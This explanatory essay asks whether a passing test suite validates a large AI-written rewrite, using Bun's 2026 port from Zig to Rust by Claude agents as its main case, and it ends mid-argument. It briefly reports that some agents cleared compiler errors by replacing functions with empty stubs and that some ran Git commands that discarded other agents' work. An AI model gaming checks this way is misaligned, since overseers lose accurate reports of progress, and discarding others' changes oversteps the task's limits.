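# Can a passing test suite validate a large AI-driven rewrite?

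## What test suites check and what a rewrite must preserve

A software rewrite replaces a program's code while keeping what the program does for its users. AI coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code with little supervision, can now translate or rebuild a codebase of hundreds of thousands of lines in days. The leading case is the 2026 rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The main evidence that such a rewrite has worked is usually that the new code passes the old test suite, a collection of programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The value of that evidence depends on how much of what a rewrite must preserve can be tested.

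### One test and the source of its answer

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. For example, a test of a function that returns the number of days in a month might run it on February 2024 and pass only if the result is 29. A large suite contains many thousands of such tests, and the suite passes only when all of them pass.

This is a unit test, because it runs one small piece of the program by itself. An integration test runs several pieces together. For example, it might generate February's invoice in a billing program, which uses the calendar function, the price list and the page layout code. A regression test checks for regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and fail in the new one. After fixing a bug, a programmer often adds the input that triggered it to the suite, in case the bug comes back. Conformance tests check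 a program against a public standard that many programs implement, as the suite test262 does for the JavaScript language. One test can fit two or three of these categories.

A test's oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In the calendar test, the oracle is the number 29, which somebody wrote down because they knew the calendar. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research and supporting records, recommends asking separately who proposes the input, who determines the expected output and what validates that expectation. In a rewrite, these questions can have different answers because the old program can serve as the oracle. For example, UniTrans, one of the translation methods in the survey, generates new inputs and runs the original program to get the expected outputs.

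The old program can supply many expected results, but they include its mistakes. For example, 1900 was not a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the old function returned 29 days for February 1900, a faithful rewrite does too. Whether that is a success depends on whether anyone wanted the mistake kept, as someone with years of stored invoices might.

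Suppose the function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Tests for February 2024, February 2023 and each of the other months will run every line and pass. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests, is then 100 per cent, but the function still wrongly treats 1900 and 2100 as leap years.

Coverage can also mislead by counting lines whose results no test checks. If a test generates an invoice and checks only that it exists, the lines that computed the amount still count as covered. Mutation testing measures this weakness by planting small faults in the code, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and calculating the share that cause at least one test to fail.

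### What passing establishes

The difference between passing a suite and preserving behaviour is easy to state exactly. Let D be the set of all permitted inputs, P the old program and Q the new one. The suite supplies a finite set T of inputs from D, with an expected result e(t) for each. Passing the suite means that

Q(t) = e(t) for every t in T.

Behavioural equivalence means that the old and new programs give the same observable results on every permitted input:

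Q(x) = P(x) for every x in D.

If the old program passed the same suite, then P and Q agree on T, at least in the respects the tests compare. This alone implies nothing about inputs outside T. Inputs here include files on disk, the time of day and the order in which network messages arrive. For a program like Bun, D includes every JavaScript program that anyone might ask it to run.

Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

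Hardware has improved since then, and at a billion multiplications a second the same job would take about seven months. But there are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to multiply at that speed.

Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that the remark is too strong if taken literally. Testing every input in a finite set proves correctness for that set, and any single test shows whether the program is correct for the input it uses. The calendar function, for example, has 119,988 possible inputs for the years 1 to 9999, and a computer can compare an old and a new version on all of them almost instantly. This is sometimes possible for small components of a rewrite, but almost never for whole programs.

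Engineers generalise from T to the rest of D, and they are often right. To justify this, they need to know something beyond the passing result, either how people chose the tests or how the new code works inside. Dijkstra argued that sampling cannot establish the correctness of a mechanism treated as a sealed box, so an argument for correctness has to draw on the mechanism's structure. In a shorter note, *EWD268*, he went further and held that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

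The larger a program is, the harder it is to get entirely right. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole program is correct at something like p^N. With 1,000 components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, that chance is about 37 per cent. The formula treats errors as independent, which they rarely are when one agent has translated every file and may repeat the same misunderstanding. Still, a codebase with thousands of files may well contain errors even if the error rate per file is very low.

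Engineers can make T much larger without writing each test by hand. Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures such as crashes. Liang and colleagues report that differential fuzzing, which combines the two, exposes discrepancies that existing suites miss. Any discrepancy proves that the two programs are not equivalent. A run that finds none supports equivalence but doesn't prove it, because the enlarged T is still finite.

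The notation above assumes that Q(t) is a definite result, but a program with undefined behaviour may not have one. Undefined behaviour is an operation for which the language guarantees nothing, so the compiled program may do anything. The standard example is reading past the end of an array in C. The memory there may hold a harmless value during the test and something else a week later, or after a change of compiler. The program can therefore fail on an input in T that it has already passed.

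### Three kinds of rewrite and the tests that survive them

A mechanical port translates a program file by file into another language and keeps the old structure, so a reviewer can compare each new file with its original. The translation can still lose behavior. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecom system in which a translation compiled but silently dropped an exemption for suspended accounts. The exemption had been in production for fifteen years. Rules like this are often undocumented and exist only in a conditional branch or an exception handler, so they may not have tests either.

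A redesign keeps a program's behaviour but divides the code into different parts. Ahmed and Galib's own method takes this approach. Their agents extract the business rules from old code in languages such as COBOL, record them in an explicit graph of operations and conditions, and then generate a new service from the graph. The new files no longer correspond to the old ones, so a reviewer has to check whether the list of rules was complete.

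Developers can also build a program from scratch against an existing suite. One example is JustHTML, a parser that turns the text of a web page into a tree of elements. Its developer, Emil Stenström, worked with coding agents and, according to the programmer Simon Willison, connected them almost from the start to html5lib-tests, a public conformance suite of 9,200 tests. Such a project need not preserve the behaviour of an old program. The suite and the standard behind it define the goal, and the builder is free to choose any behaviour that neither specifies. When the same method replaces a program that people already use, that freedom becomes a risk, because users may depend on behaviour that no test covers.

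Developers have reused the HTML suite to build parsers in several languages. It began in a Python project, and Willison notes that the Servo browser project used it to help build a parser in Rust. Willison's JavaScript port of JustHTML also used it, as did an OCaml parser that Willison (2025) describes in *AoAH Day 15*. ikyle.me's *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* describes a Swift port that passed 100 per cent of the suite. The developer also used fuzzing to find crash bugs, and had to optimise the port separately to match the speed of the JavaScript version.

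The tests can be reused on this scale because they work through the parser's outer interface. Each test contains the text of a page and the result a parser should produce from it. The test doesn't depend on a particular function, data type or programming language, so it works with any parser, given a little code to feed in the text and read back the result. Test262 has the same property because its tests are JavaScript programs. Willison (2026) reports that the Ladybird browser project began its AI-assisted port to Rust with parts of its JavaScript engine, partly because test262 covered them extensively.

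A suite tied to a program's internals cannot be reused this way. A unit test written in Zig may call an internal function by name, pass it a Zig data structure and inspect a field of the result. After a port to Rust, that function may have another name or other arguments, and after a redesign it may not exist. Somebody then has to rewrite the test along with the code, and a pass is no longer quite the same evidence as before. Liang and colleagues observe that success after a test edit can reflect a better specification or a weakened one, and that telling them apart requires a record of what changed and why.

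### Qualities that outputs do not show

Behaviour is only part of what people want from software. The usual list is the product quality model in the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which names nine characteristics. The middle column below follows the short descriptions in *ISO/IEC 25010*, a page by the software architecture project arc42. The right-hand column, which is not part of the standard, applies the model to an ordinary test suite that compares outputs.

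| Characteristic | What it concerns | What a passing suite can show |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functions that meet stated and implied needs | Right results on the tested inputs |
| Performance efficiency | Performance relative to the resources used | Little, unless a test sets a time or memory limit |
| Compatibility | Exchanging information and sharing an environment with other products | The exchanges that the tests include |
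| Interaction capability | Whether people can operate the product to reach their goals | Very little |
| Reliability | Performing over a specified period | Short runs only |
| Security | Protecting information and data | Resistance to the attacks that somebody wrote tests for |
| Maintainability | How well the intended maintainers can modify the product | Nothing directly |
| Flexibility | Adapting to other hardware or environments | The environments in which the suite ran |
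| Safety | Avoiding harm to people, property or the environment | The hazards that somebody foresaw and tested |

Tests only partly cover even the first row, because ISO/IEC define functional suitability by implied needs as well as stated ones, and implied needs are the kind that nobody wrote tests for.

Test outputs are least useful for judging maintainability. The standard's definition, which arc42 reproduces, is based on how effectively and efficiently the "intended maintainers" can change a product. A good suite makes changes safer because it catches some mistakes, but passing it today doesn't show how hard the next change will be. By this definition, maintainability also depends on who the maintainers are. Code that suits an agent able to read a thousand files in an afternoon may not suit a new employee, and vice versa.

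Much of a program's maintainability comes from its architecture, meaning how it divides into parts, what each part is responsible for and which parts depend on which. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) formally defines architecture more broadly, to include the principles that govern how a system evolves. *What is Software Architecture?*, by Bass, Clements and Kazman, defines it in terms closer to the code, as the structures needed to reason about a system.

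Suppose one version of the billing program keeps the leap-year rule in a single function that every other part calls, and another version has thirty separate copies of the rule. Both print the same invoices for every customer and every date, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. If the company expands into a country with a different calendar, the first version needs a change to one function. In the second, a programmer or an agent has to find all thirty copies, and any copy they miss will produce wrong invoices until somebody complains.

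Agents do write working code of poor internal quality. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Erik Doernenburg (2026) used agents to add a feature to CCMenu, a small Mac application. The code had to allow for a missing access token, but one agent declared the token as required. When the compiler reported an error, the agent proposed passing an empty string in place of the missing token, which would have meant changing every call. The right fix was to make the token optional by adding a single question mark to the function's declaration. Elsewhere, an agent repeated the logic for building web addresses in several places instead of calling existing functions. The code worked in these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but its code was still not high quality. Doernenburg calls the exercise an anecdote, and newer models have since surpassed both.

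Programmers call the accumulated cost of such choices technical debt. A Dagstuhl research seminar agreed to define it as design or implementation choices that are "expedient in the short term" but make later changes more costly or impossible (*Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering*, edited by Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016). The principal is what a better solution would cost now, and the interest is the extra work that accumulates until someone builds it. The definition limits the debt's effects to internal qualities, chiefly maintainability. The seminar's report adds that the most significant debt in examples from industry came from design trade-offs, which measures of code quality do not detect either.

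Ward Cunningham, who coined the technical debt metaphor, thought a little debt was harmless if it was "paid back promptly with a rewrite" (quoted in Wiese, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*). A redesign can repay debt in this way, but a mechanical port mostly does not, because it carries the old structure and any debt in it into the new language. Wiese points out that debt is a problem only in code that somebody intends to change, so a system that will run unchanged until it is retired can carry a lot of debt without harm.

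## The rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files for browsers. It also reimplements dozens of modules from Node.js, the older runtime it aims to replace. In April 2021, Jarred Sumner started writing Bun in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers manage memory themselves. He had a first version within a year. By July 2026, developers were downloading Bun more than 22 million times a month.

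Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, bought Bun in December 2025. Most of what outsiders know about the rewrite comes from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner discloses that he and others on the Bun team work at Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. Anthropic sells that model, so it benefits if the rewrite is seen as a success. It also needs Bun to work, because its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Bun's code and history are public, so outsiders can check some of the figures.

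### The memory bugs behind the change

A JavaScript engine automatically frees memory that the program can no longer reach, a process called garbage collection. Zig code has to free memory explicitly. Bun mixes the two, so for every allocation its programmers had to work out which code should free it and when. If code frees memory too early, the program may keep using it, which is a use-after-free. Freeing the same memory twice is a double-free, and never freeing it is a leak.

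Sumner lists 13 bugs, nearly all of these kinds, that the team fixed in version 1.3.14 alone. In one, Bun saved the memory address of a network message, then ran some of the user's code before sending the message. That code could detach the memory. In another, every call to one encryption function leaked about 6.5 kilobytes. The team already ran its test suite on every commit with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses while a program runs. It also fuzzed Bun continuously and had many tests for leaks.

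Sumner does not blame Zig, since other projects that use it did not have these bugs. Zig's creator criticises the quality of Bun's old code in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). Kelley also has a stake in that question, because Bun was a prominent user of Zig and Sumner had set up donations of $60,000 a year to the Zig Software Foundation.

The team had planned to adopt a strict coding style with pointer types that count the references to a value. Sumner disliked this plan because it would make the code clumsier and nothing would enforce the rules. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value and adds the cleanup code. Use-after-free and double-free bugs therefore become compiler errors, except where unsafe blocks leave memory safety to the programmer.

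Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that rewriting it by hand would take three engineers who knew the code well about a year of full-time work. He decided to spend a week testing whether Anthropic's new model could do it. He chose a mechanical port so that the team would still recognise the code, and left any restructuring for later. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions.

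### From a porting guide to code that compiled

The work began on 3 May 2026. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. The guide ran to about 600 lines, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a Pragmatic Engineer newsletter article that draws largely on Sumner's account. The guide banned Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun makes its own system calls, and Rust's asynchronous functions, because the Zig code used callbacks. Agents had to leave a comment wherever Rust's rules on shared access to memory forced them to rearrange the code, so that anyone comparing the Zig and Rust files would know why they differed.

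The second document was a table of lifetimes. In Rust, a lifetime is the part of a program's run during which a reference to some memory stays valid. Zig code has no lifetime annotations, so agents had to infer them. They read every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed lifetimes for the complicated cases. Two other agents checked each proposal. The guide and the table were then reviewed for contradictions with each other, and Sumner read both.

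He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated each file. Two more, each a separate instance of Claude, carried out an adversarial review, which means they assumed the code was wrong and looked for the fault. The reviewers compared the new file with the original and with both documents, and a fourth agent applied their corrections. Most of the later work used the same loop.

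The first attempt to translate all 1,448 files went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded the others' changes. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy, so Sumner had Claude ban those commands, along with any slow ones, and divided the work among four copies with 16 agents each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Gergely says the translation took about two days, though none of the code worked yet.

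Getting the Rust code to compile took another stage. The Zig code had compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 crates, Rust's units of compilation, so that Bun would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, and much of Bun's code had them. After agents moved that code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

The compiler errors served as a work queue. For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler's check once, grouped the errors by file and saved them. Agents then fixed the errors, reviewers examined the changes and another agent applied the corrections. Nobody ran the check again until the round ended, so that the agents wouldn't get in each other's way. Some agents cleared errors by replacing functions with empty stubs until Sumner changed the instructions. According to Gergely, this stage took about 12 hours,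 much of it while the team slept.

### From code that compiled to a passing suite

The new Bun crashed immediately when it first ran. Agents fixed the crashes one command at a time until Bun could run a test file. They then worked through the test files in random order, about 100 at a time, saving the error from each failure and fixing the code. Some of Bun's tests use up every network connection on the machine or start around 10,000 processes. Sumner capped the memory and processor time that tests could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

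The next step was continuous integration, in which servers build and test each change automatically. Bun's servers cover six platforms (Linux, macOS and Windows, each on Intel-type and Arm processors). In the two days after the first run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that the whole suite passed on Linux a day and a half later. Windows took longest. Over the following days, some builds passed on all six platforms, but later ones failed again. The build that Sumner merged passed on all six and dates from shortly after midnight Pacific time on 14 May.

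Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked by hand that they were really running. He gives counts for three of the six platforms:

| Platform | Test files | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13, Intel-type) | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 (Arm) | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 (Intel-type) | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

An assertion is a single comparison of a result with what the test expects. The last column counts each comparison made while the tests run, so one line of test code inside a loop can add thousands. The number of tests is therefore a better guide to how many different situations the suite covers, although tests also vary greatly in size.

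The port took 6,502 non-merge commits and added just over a million lines. Up to the merge, the agents produced 690 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. They also read 5.9 billion uncached tokens and 72 billion cached ones. At Anthropic's public prices, this comes to about $165,000, or $15,000 a day, excluding Sumner's time, the test servers and everything after the merge. Gergely points out that Anthropic's own cost was lower because it sells tokens at a profit.

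### The merge, early users and a late release

Sumner ran several commands by hand and merged the port into Bun's main branch on 14 May, 11 days after he began. The last Zig version, 1.3.14, had come out two days earlier. He says he was confident enough by then to commit to the rewrite but not to release it. In the following weeks the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and started continuous fuzzing of its parsers.

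The first large group of users got the port through Claude Code. Sumner says that every version of Claude Code since 2.1.181, released on 17 June, has used it, and that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a 10 per cent faster start on Linux. Simon Willison checked on his own machine whether Claude Code used the port. Willison (2026), *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, reports finding inside the program the version number 1.4.0, which Bun had not yet released as stable, and the names of 563 Rust source files. This shows that Anthropic had shipped the port, but not how well it was working.

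The database company Prisma also launched a public test version of its hosting service on the Rust port. Its engineer Alexey Orlenko, whom Sumner quotes, said the old Bun leaked memory and could not restore its database connections after a virtual machine paused and resumed. The Rust version handled both cases.

Gergely writes that Sumner had said little about the project while US export controls kept Fable off the market. Sumner published his account on 8 July, after the model became available again. By then the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The team had also fixed 128 bugs that users could still reproduce in 1.3.14, from memory leaks to the wrong colours in help text.

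These two numbers measure different things. The 19 are the mistakes in the port that people had noticed after eight weeks, before any stable release. The 128 include bugs fixed by work done after the translation, such as a systematic search for leaks, so the change of language alone did not fix all of them.

Users then waited for a stable version. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but he and Bun's account kept putting it off until 17 August. Tero Piirainen, who builds his own software on Bun and had supported it since 2022, collects their posts about the delays in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. He counted more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) and, in one month, 15,800 commits from Bun's own bot, against 790 from Sumner.

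Some developers doubted that the rewrite was finished. Tom Lockwood, a developer critical of the excitement around AI, noted on 27 July in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. It had last skipped a month in 2022. The bot's open pull requests had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood also suspected that the published figure left out much of the cost. He estimated that the total was approaching $800,000 if the work was still costing $10,000 a day.

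That daily figure is Lockwood's guess. Much of the work after the merge also went into new features and old bugs, which would have cost money in Zig too. But he is right that the $165,000 paid only for reaching a passing suite, and that getting from there to a release took much more work.

Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Sumner and four colleagues describe it in Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), *Bun 1.4*, which they signed with their first names. They count more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3.0, including some whose fixes had already shipped in Zig versions. The release also added browser automation, image processing and 1,517 more tests from Node.js's suite.

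### Regressions since August

Anyone upgrading from 1.3.14 to 1.4.0 got the port and three months of other changes at once, so it is hard to tell whether later bugs came from the port or from the other changes.

Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September. Its release notes, which Sumner signs by first name, list 202 fixed issues (Jarred, 2026, *Bun v1.4.1*). About 15 entries describe something that broke in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and some Macs could no longer find addresses on a company's private network. Other faults broke or disrupted widely used packages, including Prisma's database client.

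Jarred does not say which of these 15 came from the port. At least one probably did not. It affected converting an array that contains itself to text, which is handled by JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine that Bun takes from Apple's Safari browser. The agents did not translate that code. Tracing the others would require searching the history for the commit that first broke each feature. So it would be wrong to add these 15 to the earlier 19 and count them all as regressions from the port.

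Version 1.4.2 fixed two more regressions the next day, as Dylan (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.2*. One stopped programs that use the web framework Elysia from loading. Bun dates that bug to 1.4.1, so the port did not cause it. The other affected AsyncLocalStorage, which carries information such as a request's identity through a chain of delayed operations. The team had reworked AsyncLocalStorage for speed in 1.4.1, so the rework is a likelier cause than the port.

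Version 1.4.3 followed on 10 October, with another 166 fixes and a second large port. The team had moved Microsoft's TypeScript type checker, which finds type errors before a program runs, from Go into Bun. The new checker passed all 51,210 checks in the official conformance suite, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for something so complex. The team therefore also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the new checker's output on them with the original's.

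Users have since reported upgrades that mostly worked. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other developers, moved its service from Bun 1.3.3 to 1.4.4 in October. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, says that 1.4.4 included fixes from Bun's security advisories that month. He names two, an update to a decompression library and the removal of a compromised security certificate, which don't have much to do with translating Zig. Eric Allam is Trigger.dev's chief technology officer and was announcing a product, so he had little reason to dwell on problems.

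エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese migration log, describes four things that broke when a developer upgraded two small tools from Bun 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. A function for sending web headers was gone, and reading from a paused stream returned one piece of the data instead of all of it. Text from C libraries no longer carried its memory address, and Bun was stricter about the format of its settings file. The developer fixed each problem with a small edit and refers readers to Bun's own list of breaking changes, so at least some of these differences were probably deliberate, although they still meant that the new Bun was not equivalent to the old one for those tools.

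By late November the latest version was 1.4.5. Sumner's July count of 19 is still the only count of regressions attributed to the port.

### Speed, memory and size

Bun 1.4 is faster and smaller than 1.3 on most of the team's measurements, and it uses less memory. The port accounts for only part of the improvement. The table lists some of the figures with the changes the team credits for them.

| Measurement | Zig version | Rust version | Main change the team credits |
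|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second, Bun's own web server | 169,600 | 177,700 | Optimising Rust and C++ code together |
| Memory after 2,000 builds in one process | 6,745 MB | 609 MB | Better leak detection and Rust's automatic cleanup |
| Peak memory, Fastify web server under load | 233 MB | 120 MB | A new memory allocator for the JavaScript engine |
| Processor use in Claude Code, median | 5.8% | 2.5% | Changes to garbage collection and the allocator |

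The gains most closely linked to the new language are modest. In July Sumner measured improvements of 2.8 to 4.8 per cent in web server throughput and 2.2 to 4.7 per cent in three common build tasks. He attributes them to the compiler, which can now optimise across the boundary between Bun's own code and the C++ libraries it uses. But he compared 1.3.14 with the July code, so two months of other changes may have contributed.

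The leak in the second row is a mixed case, because Rust made the repair easier but people and agents still had to do it. Each build in the old version leaked about 3 megabytes, so a server that rebuilt its files on every request would eventually run out of memory. The team found leaks like this with better tools after the port. It had tried similar work in Zig but never merged it, because it could not be confident that the changes were right without automatic cleanup.

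Other changes saved the most memory. Jarred and colleagues report that peak memory fell by 13 to 48 per cent across seven web servers and frameworks, and they attribute this mainly to changes to the allocator, the component that assigns memory. Those changes would probably have helped the Zig version too. Later releases reduced memory use further. After a period of load and three minutes idle, one Next.js site used 1,303 megabytes in version 1.3.14, 222 in 1.4.0 and 142 in 1.4.1. Jarred attributes the last drop to a change that makes the JavaScript engine discard compiled code that a program no longer uses.

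Sumner separates the port's effect from that of later changes only for binary size. The port alone made Bun 6.8 megabytes smaller on Linux, 5.5 on macOS and 3.8 on Windows, largely because the Zig code relied heavily on a feature that generates code during compilation. The port and later work on linking and language data together reduced Bun for Linux from 88 megabytes in the last Zig version to 70 in the July preview, but the finished release in August was 77. On macOS, that release was up to 1 megabyte larger than the last Zig version, so other changes had added more than the port saved.

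Nearly all these measurements come from Bun's team. Most outside tests don't measure the effects of the rewrite. For example, The Stack Sentinel's *Bun vs Node.js benchmark* (2026) found Bun 1.4.5 almost 50 per cent faster than Node.js at sorting numbers and searching text. Both tasks depend heavily on the JavaScript engine, and the comparison does not include the Zig version.

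## Three views of what a passing suite justifies

Sumner merged the Rust port on the day the old test suite passed on all six platforms. Engineers disagree about whether the passing suite justified the merge. Some think a large suite is enough if the code also goes through automated review and a staged release. Others reply that new code lacks the years of use, repair and human understanding that old code has. A third group trusts neither old tests nor people reading the code, and wants machines to check far more. This section restates their arguments as numbered premises, which are easier to test.

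### The case for merging

Sumner asks how anyone can review a change that adds more than a million lines. His answer combines the test suite with adversarial review and "fixing the process that generates the code instead of hand-fixing the code". His full argument, drawn from this answer and the rest of his account, has six premises.

1. The old program is the standard. The port was meant to change Bun's behaviour as little as possible, so the right check was "the exact same test suite we already use for testing Bun".
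2. The suite, being written in TypeScript, does not depend on the language underneath. Willison concludes that it "could act as a conformance suite".
3. A mechanical port keeps the structure. In Sumner's words, "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code."
4. The author of a change did not review it. Two separate instances of Claude, which had not seen the author's reasoning, looked for faults in every line.
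5. Correcting the process removes faults in batches. For example, agents kept writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within hours the habit stopped.
6. "Merging into main isn't a versioned release." Users of preview versions could find more faults while the stable version stayed on Zig.

The claim about structure is the most important because it gives supporters a reason, beyond the tests themselves, to trust the program on inputs outside the suite. An agent that translates line by line will make mistakes, but it is unlikely to invent a new rule for inputs that no test covers. If the agents had designed Bun from scratch, supporters could have pointed only to the size of the suite.

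Close translation protects less well against lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. Most of the 19 known regressions were of this kind, and a reviewer comparing the two files side by side can easily miss them.

Willison's comparison with a conformance suite is right about reuse, but it may suggest that Bun's suite is more thorough than it is. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, Lawson (2026) describes letting an agent work through the official tests for IndexedDB, the database standard built into web browsers. He judged that a score near 100 per cent would make him reasonably certain that the implementation had no bugs. Those tests follow a written standard, so people can check which parts of it lack tests. Bun's own functions have no comparable standard, and much of its suite grew as the team added features and fixed bugs.

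Some supporters claim more for a passing suite than Sumner does. Gergely lists three conditions for repeating the method: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase, a willingness to spend heavily on tokens, and tests so thorough that once they all pass, "you know it works". No finite suite can meet that last condition. Sumner had a passing suite on 14 May and was still not confident enough to release.

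His case also rests on his view that the realistic alternative to the port was to keep fixing the same kinds of memory bugs one at a time. If so, the port only had to be better than staying with Zig, and a team might reasonably accept a few dozen regressions to be rid of a whole class of crashes.

Sumner presents a choice between a style guide and a language that enforces the rules. Kelley objects that this leaves out another option, assigning engineers to find bugs, which he thinks is the main way projects get rid of them. His example is TigerBeetle, a database also written in Zig, whose developers put in the time. Akita (2026), a firm supporter of the port, concedes part of this in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written*. He praises Sumner's procedure and would have done something similar, but he doesn't treat that as showing that Bun had to leave Zig.

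### The case that new code is unproven

Oren Eini, a database developer who writes as Ayende, made the general case against large AI rewrites in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, before the Bun port. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), who founded the security training company PentesterLab, made a related argument in March. The programmer Jiacai Liu applied the worry about understanding to Bun itself two days after the merge. Their combined arguments have these premises.

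1. Old code has earned trust in ways that go beyond its tests. People reviewed and corrected it, users checked it, and it "survived the production environment and production loads", as Ayende puts it.
2. A replacement starts without that record. "The entirely new code has no validated quality yet." This holds even if an AI wrote the old code too.
3. Users depend on behaviour that nobody promised them. Ayende cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on everything it observably does. This includes its speed and the order in which it lists items.
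4. Many protections are invisible from outside. PentesterLab calls them "scars": odd branches, strict checks and cautious defaults that someone added after an attack or a failure.
5. Somebody has to understand the code when it fails. Liu (2026) objects that Bun now contains thousands of commits "that no human has fully read", so an engineer chasing a strange fault six months later may have nobody to ask.
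6. A second AI cannot supply what is missing. Ayende argues that a reviewing agent needs an unambiguous statement of what the system should do, and that writing one is what programmers already call coding.

The best example of a lost scar comes from vinext, an experimental replacement for the web framework Next.js. One engineer at Cloudflare built it with agents in a week, for about $1,100 in tokens. Next.js has an undocumented rule that requests carrying login details do not use the shared cache. The agents worked from the specification and missed the rule, so vinext stored the first logged-in user's response and served it to every later visitor. PentesterLab takes the case from a report by the security company Hacktron, whose scanner found 24 flaws in vinext.

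This is strong evidence about rebuilding software from its documentation, but it applies only partly to Bun. Bun's agents worked from the old code and translated the odd branches along with everything else, whether or not their purpose was clear. Such a branch is at greater risk in a mechanical port when it depends on how the old language or compiler behaved, because a faithful translation of the text doesn't preserve the protection it provided.

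Ayende's argument about unvalidated code needs a similar adjustment. He was mainly thinking of agents that regenerate part of a system from scratch and throw away weeks of careful guidance. A mechanical port keeps most of the decisions from that guidance, but it cannot keep the evidence that this particular code holds up under load.

Only actual use can supply that evidence, and a staged release is one way to collect it. Claude Code ran on the port for two months before the stable release, so the objection had weakened between 14 May and 20 August. It still applied, because Claude Code is one program and exercises only the parts of Bun that it needs.

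Both camps cite Joel Spolsky's 2000 essay, *Things You Should Never Do*, which argued against rewriting large programs from scratch. Ayende considers it entirely relevant to coding agents, while Willison thinks that current agents "change that equation". Spolsky gave two reasons. The first was that a rewrite takes years, during which competitors move ahead, and an 11-day port largely removes that delay. The second was that old code contains fixes for bugs that people found through long use. Rewriting the code faster doesn't preserve those fixes, and it leaves less time to notice what is missing. Gergely's account of why rewrites fail mentions only the time they take, which may explain why he finds the new method so promising.

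Liu's worry is most justified where the agents departed from the original. Liu overstates it in saying that nobody has ever understood the system, since a programmer who knew a Zig file can probably follow its translation. But the agents had to decide which code owns each piece of memory, and they moved code between units to break circular dependencies. No Zig programmer had made those decisions, so nobody on the team could rely on remembering them.

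### Kelley's dilemma

Sumner justified the rewrite with a list of bugs in the Zig version, and those bugs had reached users despite the test suite. Kelley asks how the same suite could then be good enough for a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed. His question amounts to a dilemma:

- If the suite catches nearly all serious bugs, the Zig version should not have had so many, and the main reason for the rewrite disappears.
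- If the suite misses many serious bugs, a pass does not show that the new code is free of them, and the main evidence for the rewrite disappears.

Kelley must be using "unreviewed" to mean that no person had reviewed all of the code. Agents had reviewed every line, and Sumner says he read a lot of it beside the Zig original and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies. Kelley also treats the suite as the whole argument for shipping, which fits Gergely's version better than Sumner's. The dilemma is still worth answering, because Sumner relied on the suite more than on anything else.

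The usual reply is that Kelley runs two tasks together. Write P for the old program and Q for the new one, as before, and let S(x) be the result that users should get on input x. An old bug is an input where

P(x) ≠ S(x).

A regression is an input where

P(x) = S(x) but Q(x) ≠ S(x).

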